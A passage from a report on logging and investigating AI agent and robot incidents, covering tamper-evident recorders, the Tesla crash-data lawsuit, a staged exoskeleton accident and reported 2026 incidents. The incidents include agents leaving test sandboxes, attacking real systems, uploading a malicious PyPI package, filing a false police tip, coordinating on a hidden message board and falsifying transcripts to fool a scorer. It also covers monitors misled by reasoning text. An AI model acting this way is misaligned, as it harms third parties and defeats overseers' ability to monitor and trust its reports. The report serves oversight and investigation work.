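In tests on simulated tasks of 10,000 entries, recording an entry took a median of 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes, compared with 20 millionths and 272 bytes for a plain log. Closing an epoch and signing its fingerprint took about 30 milliseconds, but the software could do this in the background. These delays are negligible for most AI agents.

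The cost of the deposits depends on how often the recorder makes them. For 100,000 entries in epochs of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues project fees of $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. At one entry a second, someone could rewrite up to 100 seconds of entries before the next deposit. Epochs of ten entries would cut this to ten seconds but raise the fees on the secondary network to $22.95.

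To test detection, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. The plain log revealed nothing. The other versions detected these shares of the attacks, with no false alarms:

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and public deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
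| Present a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions at one position out of ten, the last entry, for the same reason as in the four-entry example. The most important result is in the bottom row, where only the public deposit exposed a forger who altered an entry and recalculated everything after it, in effect writing a second version of the history. The perfect scores come from a single run of attacks that the system should catch, according to the mathematics. They confirm that the software works as designed, but they are weak evidence of how often people would discover tampering in practice.

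Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge several limits. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace, and nobody can tell from the log alone that an entry is missing from within an epoch. Once an intruder controls the machine, new entries can't be trusted. If the operator loses the log's contents, the published fingerprint proves only that a log existed. An operator can also delay a deposit to gain time to rewrite the log, so somebody has to watch for late deposits.

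The paper suggests that future versions could run the interception software in a protected part of the processor that lets outsiders verify which program it is running. This would make it harder for an operator to switch off recording unnoticed.

### NovaFabric

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a second open-source recorder, which puts more emphasis on packaging evidence for later use. It stores each run of an agent as a folder of ordinary files, called a Run Capsule. It captures requests to models and tools as they are sent, so the files don't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. It also produces a signed export for auditors, called an Evidence Bundle.

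Three mechanisms protect a capsule. A digital signature ties it to a particular key, a timestamp from an outside authority shows that it existed by a certain time, and an append-only Merkle log makes it hard to replace later without detection. The software can also report that a capsule is intact but not trusted, which is useful because a forger can put a valid signature on a false record using their own key.

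The software's seal was recently extended to cover file names as well as file contents. Without the names, someone could swap the labels on two test results without changing the results themselves. The software also now verifies a timestamp before accepting it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's report contains no new experiments on overhead or detection. A companion paper evaluated an earlier release, and he has not yet repeated that evaluation with the new seal.

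By default, NovaFabric "fails open", meaning that the agent keeps running if the recorder breaks. This makes companies more willing to install the software, since it can't stop their work. But anyone who can crash the recorder can then act unrecorded. For an AI agent's most dangerous actions, it seems better to require that the entry be safely stored before the agent acts. A company could let its agent keep reading files while the recorder is down but block it from deleting them or sending anything out.

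### Keeping the recorder out of the system's reach

An agent that can run any command on a computer can also delete the logs on that computer, stop the recorder, or copy the key that signs the entries. An agent told to free up disk space might well delete a large folder of old logs without trying to hide anything.

The recorder should run on a separate machine, under an account that the agent can't use. The agent's machine should be able to add entries but not change or remove them. Network rules should force every tool call to pass through the recorder, so that the agent can't reach a tool by another route and leave no entry. Whatever the agent leaves behind also needs careful handling. NovaFabric, for example, removes any links that an agent has planted in its capsule, because following one could lead the software to a file elsewhere. It also records the removal.

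Even a recorder that only accepts new entries can lose old ones if it overwrites them when full. If the store has room for 100,000 entries, an agent that issues 100,000 trivial commands will erase the record of everything it did before. Copying entries elsewhere before they are overwritten prevents this, as long as the copying keeps up with the new entries.

On a drone or a robot, a separate box with a one-way data feed, such as the ethical black box, keeps the record away from the machine's own software. People then pose the greater danger to the record, because someone has possession of the box after an accident.

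### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot controls speed and steering but requires the driver to supervise. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car drove through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

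*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui for the *Washington Post*, uses court records and interviews to reconstruct what happened to one car's crash data. The car's computer compiled what its cameras had detected, and what its software had processed and commanded, into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. The car uploaded the file to Tesla immediately after the crash, and Tesla's servers sent back an automatic confirmation. Moments later the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. The data remained on the chip, but other data could overwrite it.

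About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers, including the one that contained the snapshot, to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive for him. The investigator later testified that the technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician said under oath that he had never switched on the computer with the snapshot. Tesla later withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day. An expert for the victims' side said that switching on the computer starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that could have destroyed the snapshot.

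Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, Angulo sued in 2022, and the court combined the cases. Judge Beth Bloom described the dispute over the crash data in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It normally indexes snapshots under two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip. Tesla said it had searched for both, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

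In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla proposed switching on the computer that contained the snapshot. The plaintiffs' technical consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected strongly, and in October he worked from a forensic copy of the chip instead. Within minutes he found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Five and a half years after the crash, Tesla acknowledged that the file had been on its servers all along.

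The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data, alleging that someone had tried to delete the snapshot from the servers and that Tesla had steered the police investigator away from requesting it. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a Tesla software engineer and manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. Tesla denied intending to conceal the file. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and said that Tesla would have been glad to have the snapshot, because it showed that McGee had time to react.

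Bloom ruled in April 2025 that there wasn't enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. She found Tesla negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data. She refused their request to rule against Tesla without a trial, partly because they now had the data and three months to prepare. She did not explain in her order why Tesla's index had no entry for a file that was on its servers.

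Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that in August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%. Tesla owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It is hard to know how much the missing data contributed to this outcome. Tesla (2025) complained in its request for a new trial that three witnesses had testified only about this data. The company argued that its conduct after the crash was irrelevant to whether the car was defective, and that the accusations of a cover-up had inflamed the jury. It also pointed out that Bloom had ruled the data issue irrelevant to punitive damages, yet had let the plaintiffs tell jurors that it showed "consciousness of guilt".

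Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which is not a party to the case, filed a brief in July asking the court to reverse the judgment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

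A hash chain would not have prevented this dispute, because the recovered data was intact and the problem was getting hold of it. An outside deposit might have helped. If the car had sent the snapshot's fingerprint and file number to the owner or the police as well as to Tesla, that recipient would have known from the start that the snapshot existed, and Tesla could not have concluded in good faith that the car had never sent one.

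The automatic deletion also made the record more fragile, because the car marked its own copy for deletion once the other copy had arrived. The evidence survived because the police kept the wrecked car's electronics for five years and nothing overwrote the part of the chip that held it. Greentheonly told the *Post* that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not recover it after a similar accident today.

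### Who should keep the record

Each possible custodian has different strengths and weaknesses:

| Custodian | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer or developer | Has the tools to read the data, and a copy far from the crash | May be the defendant, and outsiders can't tell whether its search was thorough |
| Operator or owner | Controls the machine and can preserve it | May be at fault, or may not know what the machine contains |
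| Independent body | Has no stake in the outcome | Needs money, expertise and strong security, and has only what others send it |
| Several of these | A loss or forgery by one need not destroy the evidence | Costs more, and gives thieves more places to look |

Owners can lose evidence without meaning to. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman, who was not involved in the case, says a memory card behind a Tesla's dashboard can store more data than the car sends to the company. He advises owners to make sure nobody touches the computer after a serious crash, and to document who has had the card at every stage. But the insurer often takes over a wrecked car. Mike Nelson, a lawyer on the same panel, described cases in which an insurer sold the wreck and its parts ended up all over North America.

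The operator of a military drone usually keeps its logs, so any body that judges the operator's conduct has to rely on the operator's own evidence. An inspectorate with the right security clearance could keep a second copy. If the armed forces refuse to share the contents, the inspectorate could at least keep cryptographic fingerprints of the logs and use them to check that the log it sees after an incident is the one that existed on the day of the flight.

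Choosing who keeps the fingerprints is easier than choosing who keeps the contents, because the fingerprints are tiny and reveal almost nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough within one organisation. They add that two companies that already trust the same auditor or timestamping service can use it, which may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They consider a public blockchain most useful to parties who never agreed on a neutral third party, such as two companies whose agents dealt with each other once and caused damage.

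The contents are more sensitive, so an independent body could store an encrypted copy to limit the harm from a leak. But if only the operator has the key and refuses to hand it over, nobody else can read the copy. The parties could instead split the key between the independent body and a court, so that neither could read the contents alone and the operator couldn't block access.

Combining these arrangements seems best. The manufacturer and the operator would each keep the contents, an independent body would keep an encrypted copy, and all three would keep the fingerprints. The copies must also be independent in practice. If each of three custodians has a 1% chance of losing its copy, and the losses are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. That calculation no longer applies if one automatic command can delete all three copies. A car or drone should therefore keep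 its own copy of a serious incident until a custodian other than the manufacturer confirms that it has received the file and can open it.

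## Finding an incident and reconstructing what happened

Accident investigators try to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, as Winfield and colleagues explain in their framework for robot accidents. A good record helps most directly with the first question, but only after somebody notices the incident. People usually notice at once when a robot injures a worker, but when a company stores millions of transcripts from AI agents, finding the few that show an incident can be the hardest part.

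### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

RoboTIPS, a British research project, has staged a series of mock robot accidents to test the ethical black box together with the human side of an investigation. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Bristol in February 2024 that involved an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that a person wears, in this case to help the arms lift heavy objects.

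In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift boxes in a warehouse while Mike supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Mike goes home, and Paul carries on alone against his manager's advice. A box then falls on Paul's face, and a second supervisor finds him unconscious.

Volunteers played the parts and made up their own lines. For safety, only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot beforehand. The others knew only their own roles, so they saw the accident or its aftermath for the first time, as real witnesses would. Two more volunteers acted as investigators, who arrived after the performance and knew only what type of robot was involved.

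The ethical black box stored 12 values once a second. Half came from the muscle-control system: readings from sensors on each biceps and triceps, and the resulting signals to each elbow motor. The other half were the position, turning force and temperature of each elbow. The recorder captured no muscle-sensor readings because of a fault on the day.

The investigators inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and then read the log. Paul said the exoskeleton had suddenly stopped responding while he was lifting a box. His manager thought Paul was upset after the scuffle and had made a wrong movement. In the log, every value dropped to zero at the time of the fall, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. This supported Paul's account, although they criticised his decision to work unsupervised.

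They were much less sure about Mike's fall. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggests that Paul may not have pushed him, but they could not be confident without the muscle data. Even a complete log might not have settled the question, because a shove can take less than a second and fall between two records, and a person can push from the shoulder without bending the elbow.

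The finding about Paul's fall also needs some caution. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but the investigators noted that zeros could also come from a faulty recorder. They recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry meaning that the robot is on and working. Their caution seems right, especially as the recorder had already failed to capture some data that day. A power loss was still the better explanation because it also fitted Paul's account and the paramedic's difficulty in moving his arm.

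The log also did not show that the power failed in the middle of a lift. That part of the finding came from the story, because the project team had disconnected the exoskeleton while the volunteer was not moving a box, for safety. In a real accident, the turning force recorded just before the zeros could show whether the arm was holding a load.

Afterwards, the investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask more specific questions. They also saw a risk in this, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. One compromise would be to hear each witness's account first, then read the log and go back with questions. The investigators also found the data hard to interpret and asked for a tool that could plot it or play it back as an animation.

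A single staged accident can't show how often a black box leads investigators to the right answer. A better test would be to give one team the log and another only the witnesses' accounts, then compare both teams' conclusions with the script of the accident.

### Anthropic's first search

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found the three incidents on which it later tested its monitors. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

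The earliest incident happened in April, so evidence of it had been stored for about three months. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either. In one incident, Claude had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it within about an hour, but nobody seems to have traced it to Anthropic.

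Anthropic acknowledged that it and the company that built the tests could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed a sample, which works well for measuring common behaviour but is unlikely to catch rare incidents. A random 1% sample, for example, would have had only a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs.

The July search also missed an incident. Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One of these runs, from January, contained the fourth incident, in which the stop command had failed.

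Anthropic explains that, to disclose the incidents quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look instead of applying the same test to every file. A more basic problem seems to be that the search covered only runs that Anthropic believed might have had internet access. The incidents happened because people were wrong about whether runs had internet access. The instructions told Claude it had none, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the connection was open.

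### Searching 481 million transcripts

For the next search, Anthropic gathered about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It then searched them in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access in the transcripts themselves, such as public web addresses. It selected 9.2 million, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for incidents.

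This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. It was better designed than the first search because it looked for evidence of what had happened, regardless of what anyone believed about how the tests were set up.

The first stage has to use few enough resources to run on everything, and it should select too much rather than too little, because the second stage examines only what the first selects. The chance of finding an incident is the product of the two stages' success rates. If the first stage selects 95% of real incidents and the second recognises 90% of those, the search finds about 86% of all real incidents.

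Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small check on the search. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of harm. For example, if an agent deleted the wrong files on an internal server, its transcript might contain no public address and never reach the second stage.

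A reviewing model can also be misled by what it reads. Anthropic's monitor of reasoning text missed the PyPI incident because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, but about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning text. In another incident, however, the model eventually described in its reasoning text the harm it was causing, and the monitor flagged nothing without that text. Reviewing every selected transcript both with and without the reasoning text would cover both cases, but could nearly double the cost.

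### Incidents that nobody had noticed

In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites or servers, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

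According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police about the submission on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

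Once the police knew about the tip, they found their own record of it in the website's list of submissions, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam label probably prevented harm, but it also meant that nobody had a reason to ask who had sent the tip.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breaks into a system after failing to abort its task | January 2026 | August, when Anthropic collects transcripts for METR | About seven months |
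| Earliest of the three incidents found in July | April 2026 | 24 July, in Anthropic's first search | About three months |
| False murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October, when Anthropic tells the police | 81 days |

A 30-day deletion policy would have erased all three before they were discovered. Even an earlier search for break-ins might have missed the false tip, because filling in a public form isn't a break-in. A simpler and possibly more useful check would have been to list every form that an agent sends to a real website and have a person review any addressed to the police.

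### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, investigators knew that something serious had happened but had to work out what over a thousand agents had done. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to help: Wijk and Cotra from METR, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the results.

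The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but the agents discovered they could leave messages in a store of software packages they all used. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked mainly from a copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries, and from about 1,300 transcripts, and also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The evidence improved with each visit:

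| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the attack. For the third visit, it simply selected every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the board's address. This method is better because nobody has to know in advance what the attack looked like. The researchers discovered that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts only when they had the larger set. The single two-day visit originally planned would not have revealed this.

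The transcripts contained too much text for people to read in full. Many ran to several million tokens. Even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free, or about $300 per transcript. At the same rate, the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second stage would cost $2.8 billion, although most of them were probably much shorter. A company can search many transcripts, but it can afford to investigate only some of them in depth.

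### Tracing messages to agents

About 87% of the board's entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. Around 63,000 were individual messages. Agents signed many of these with names they had made up, so a signature alone didn't show which transcript a message belonged to.

An AI analyst traced a message by searching the transcripts for the tool call that posted it. This identified the agent that sent the message, and the surrounding text showed what that agent was trying to do. If another transcript showed an agent reading the message and changing its plans, the researchers could follow an instruction from one agent to the next. They found this way that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with the same coordinating agent.

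The same method allowed them to estimate how much evidence they had. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one:

- For 93, they found the exact action that had posted the message.
- For six, they could identify the agent but not the action.
- For one, they could not find the agent.

From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the second figure could plausibly be between 86% and 97%. A separate estimate, based on how often the agents' computers were reset, suggested that resets removed 3–4% of the activity, which is consistent with the tracing.

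The estimate was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. With the transcripts alone, nobody could have known that the first 285 covered less than a third of the attack. But the estimate covers only activity on the board. Agents also passed messages elsewhere, including on outside services, and the estimate would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The researchers believe that only a small minority of the agents' communication happened off the board.

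### Working out when each action happened

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times in the time available. This made it hard to tell, for example, whether one agent had copied a technique from another or discovered it first.

The researchers estimated when each action took place from the moments when an agent happened to see the real time, such as when it ran a command that displays the date. They spaced the actions between those moments evenly in time. For example, if an agent saw the time 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, the estimate for step 110 is 14:05. But if step 105 was a command that took eight minutes, step 110 really happened at about 14:09.

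To check the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the true time. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was wrong by about nine hours. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together, which makes them easy to estimate. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

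That is good enough to show how the attack grew over several days, but not always to tell which of two events came first. In one case, an agent seemed to have tampered with its transcript before the message board existed. The researchers think the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the event wasn't tampering.

### What the investigators could not establish

Most of the transcripts had small gaps. When an agent's computer was reset, the agent's memory went back to an earlier point and the recent part of its transcript disappeared, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages from itself that it did not remember sending. Other transcripts ended too early. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. The researchers suspect something outside the agents stopped them, but they don't know what.

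At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the recorded command or result differs from what really happened. All the examples the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognise. Better falsifications would be harder to find, and the researchers' automatic search missed some cases they already knew about. The agents' reasoning text suggests that they wanted to fool an automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

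A hash chain would have protected these false entries along with the true ones. The agents' reasoning text was more useful, because they made little effort to disguise it and often wrote openly about falsifying their transcripts. A recorder that leaves out reasoning text, as Agent Flight Recorder does, would have lost this evidence.

The board itself may also have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had already gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages but none succeed, and think it unlikely that anyone altered the copy much. Heavy traffic from agents had caused an outage on 4 July, and two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh version of the software store, which erased the messages on an older board there. The repair was reasonable, but it destroyed evidence that OpenAI could have copied first.

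OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the researchers. The scope excluded agents' use of similar boards during training since May, their later break-in to OpenAI's systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The researchers could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had closed off access to it. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about the report partly because they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

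The AI analysts were another weakness. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

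The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They checked its work where they could, but it produced well over a thousand pages. Repeating part of the analysis with a different company's model would have been a useful check, since unrelated models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

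These problems affect some findings more than others. The broad account of the attack is based on thousands of messages and on transcripts that agree with them. Wijk and colleagues also found that the times when Hugging Face says it cut off access match the transcripts. The exact number of falsified transcripts and the claim that no agent erased its own history are much less certain.

### What each system should have logged

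In each case, the investigators spent time inferring something that the system could have recorded when it happened:

| Case | What was missing | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Exoskeleton | Whether zeros meant a power loss or a faulty recorder | A heartbeat from a recorder with its own battery, and the status of each sensor |
| Exoskeleton | Whether Paul pushed Mike | Muscle signals and movement many times a second, including at the shoulder |
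| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Which runs had reached the internet | Every outside connection, recorded by the network and labelled with the run |
| False police tip | Any sign that a form needed attention | Every form sent to a real website, with the recipient and contents |
| OpenAI's agents | When each action happened | A time on every tool call |
| OpenAI's agents | What happened before a reset, and why many agents stopped at once | A copy of the transcript before each reset, and the cause of every reset and stop |
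| OpenAI's agents | Which commands really ran | A second record of commands, made outside the agent's reach |

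## Establishing why the system acted as it did

A complete log can show that a drone turned into a restricted zone, or that an AI agent uploaded a malicious file, without showing why. How investigators can find the cause depends largely on whether a person wrote the rules the system followed.

### When the log contains the reason

If a rule-based system logs the conditions it checked and the rules it applied, a second program can answer the question "Why did you do that?" by working backwards through the log. Suppose the stray drone had run on such rules and stored this trace:

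| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:15:20 | Receiver noise above limit: conclude "jamming ahead" |
| 10:15:20 | Rule 7 applies: if there is jamming ahead, take the shortest detour |
| 10:15:20 | Rule 9 applies: stay outside the restricted zone |
| 10:15:21 | Rule 7 ranks above rule 9: choose the detour through the zone |
| 10:15:22 | Turn left 40 degrees |

The drone turned left because its software had chosen the detour. The software chose the detour because rule 7 ranks above rule 9, and rule 7 applied because the receiver had measured too much noise. Every such series of explanations ends at a sensor reading or a human decision, such as the ranking, and investigators can then question the person who made that decision. The trace also includes rule 9, so investigators can see why the drone didn't stay outside the zone.

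Investigators can test this explanation by feeding the stored inputs into a copy of the software, lowering the noise reading, and checking whether the drone now keeps to its route. If it still turns, the logged reason was wrong or incomplete. Even an accurate trace may not show whether the noise came from a loose cable, and it can't show why the programmer ranked the rules in that order.

A neural network has no such rules to log. An AI agent's reasoning text can't replace them, because it may not match what caused the next action. It is safer to treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it reassessed its own cybersecurity incidents.

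### Claude Mythos 5 and the Python package

One of the incidents Anthropic found in July involved Claude Mythos 5, then among its most capable models. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions described a simulation and, as in the other incidents, wrongly said that it had no internet access. By its 30th action, the model had reached the real internet with credentials it found in the exercise.

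The model had also found a document indicating that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. It decided to register a package under that name, fill it with malicious code and wait for the target to install it. Most of the run's 1,881 actions went into getting the package onto PyPI. The model looked for a phone number to open an email account, tried to get money to pay for one, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

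Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. One company's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

In its July report, Anthropic accepted Claude's own account and wrote that Claude had believed PyPI was part of the simulation. It called this belief arguably reasonable and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, Anthropic also blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.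 By then it had applied four methods to the transcripts.

### Reading the reasoning text

The first method was to read what the model wrote before each action. At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and not okay, but then said it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

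To see whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool call result to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning text clearly treated only three results, or about 1%, as a sign of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

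The comparison doesn't quite establish Anthropic's conclusion that the context biased how the model read the evidence. The separate copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it. The copies also had not seen the instruction that said there was no internet access, and a realistic certificate is weaker evidence to a model that has been told to expect a realistic simulation. Anthropic made a similar point in July, noting that such exercises often include realistic details.

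The model's handling of particular pieces of evidence is harder to excuse. It took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged, although the year really was 2026. When security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors. It also never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet, even while looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which an exercise would be unlikely to include.

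The main weakness of this method is that a model doesn't always write down everything that influences it. Reading the text can show that the model mentioned a doubt and then dismissed it, but if the text mentions no doubt, the model may still have had one.

### Asking follow-up questions

For the second method, Anthropic copied the transcript up to a chosen point, added a question as if a person had interrupted, and sampled the model's answers. Asking at many points shows how the answers change over the run.

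Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, around action 70, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online. Near action 1,690, the software replaced the long transcript with a summary so that the model could keep working, and the figure rose to about 40%. The summary added no new evidence, so the change in wording probably altered the answers.

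The intended audience also affected the answers. When the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with people. The result is consistent with that explanation, but an invitation to write privately may also lead a model with no prior doubts to give a more doubtful answer.

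Some answers contradicted each other. In one exchange, the model gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. In 56% of the cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm, it responded to the same challenge by insisting that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. Anthropic points out that at least one answer in each contradictory pair can't be an honest report of what the model believed, but it isn't possible to tell from the answers which one.

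The wording of a question can also change the answer. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, the model said yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, and the model conceded every time that it was not authorised. The second question may have made the model consider something it had overlooked, or may have signalled the expected answer. Either way, the concession is poor evidence of what the model had concluded before the attack.

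### Rerunning the model with edited evidence

In the third method, resampling, researchers edit the transcript, rerun the model many times from that point, and compare how often it takes the action with and without the edit. If nothing else differs between the runs, the edit probably caused any clear difference in behaviour. This method doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own behaviour.

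Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from action 67, just before it committed to uploading the package. In some reruns, the researchers added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details. With these signs, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed near 45%. When rerun from action 58, before it had done any harm, the model acted outside that environment roughly 74% to 89% of the time, and evidence that the systems were real or fake made no significant difference.

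The model's acknowledgement that a target "might be real" is only weak evidence that it knew it was attacking real systems. In one rerun, it described the package registry as looking real, "or a very complete simulation", and proceeded. When Anthropic asked the model after these reruns whether its actions might affect real people or systems, only 17% of the answers acknowledged that they might, compared with 10% without the added evidence, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Still, the reruns show that raising the possibility of a real target was not enough to stop the model.

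A plain statement worked much better. The researchers added a line to a tool's output saying that the host was live on the public internet, not a replica. The share of reruns in which the model tried its original upload route fell to 0%, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

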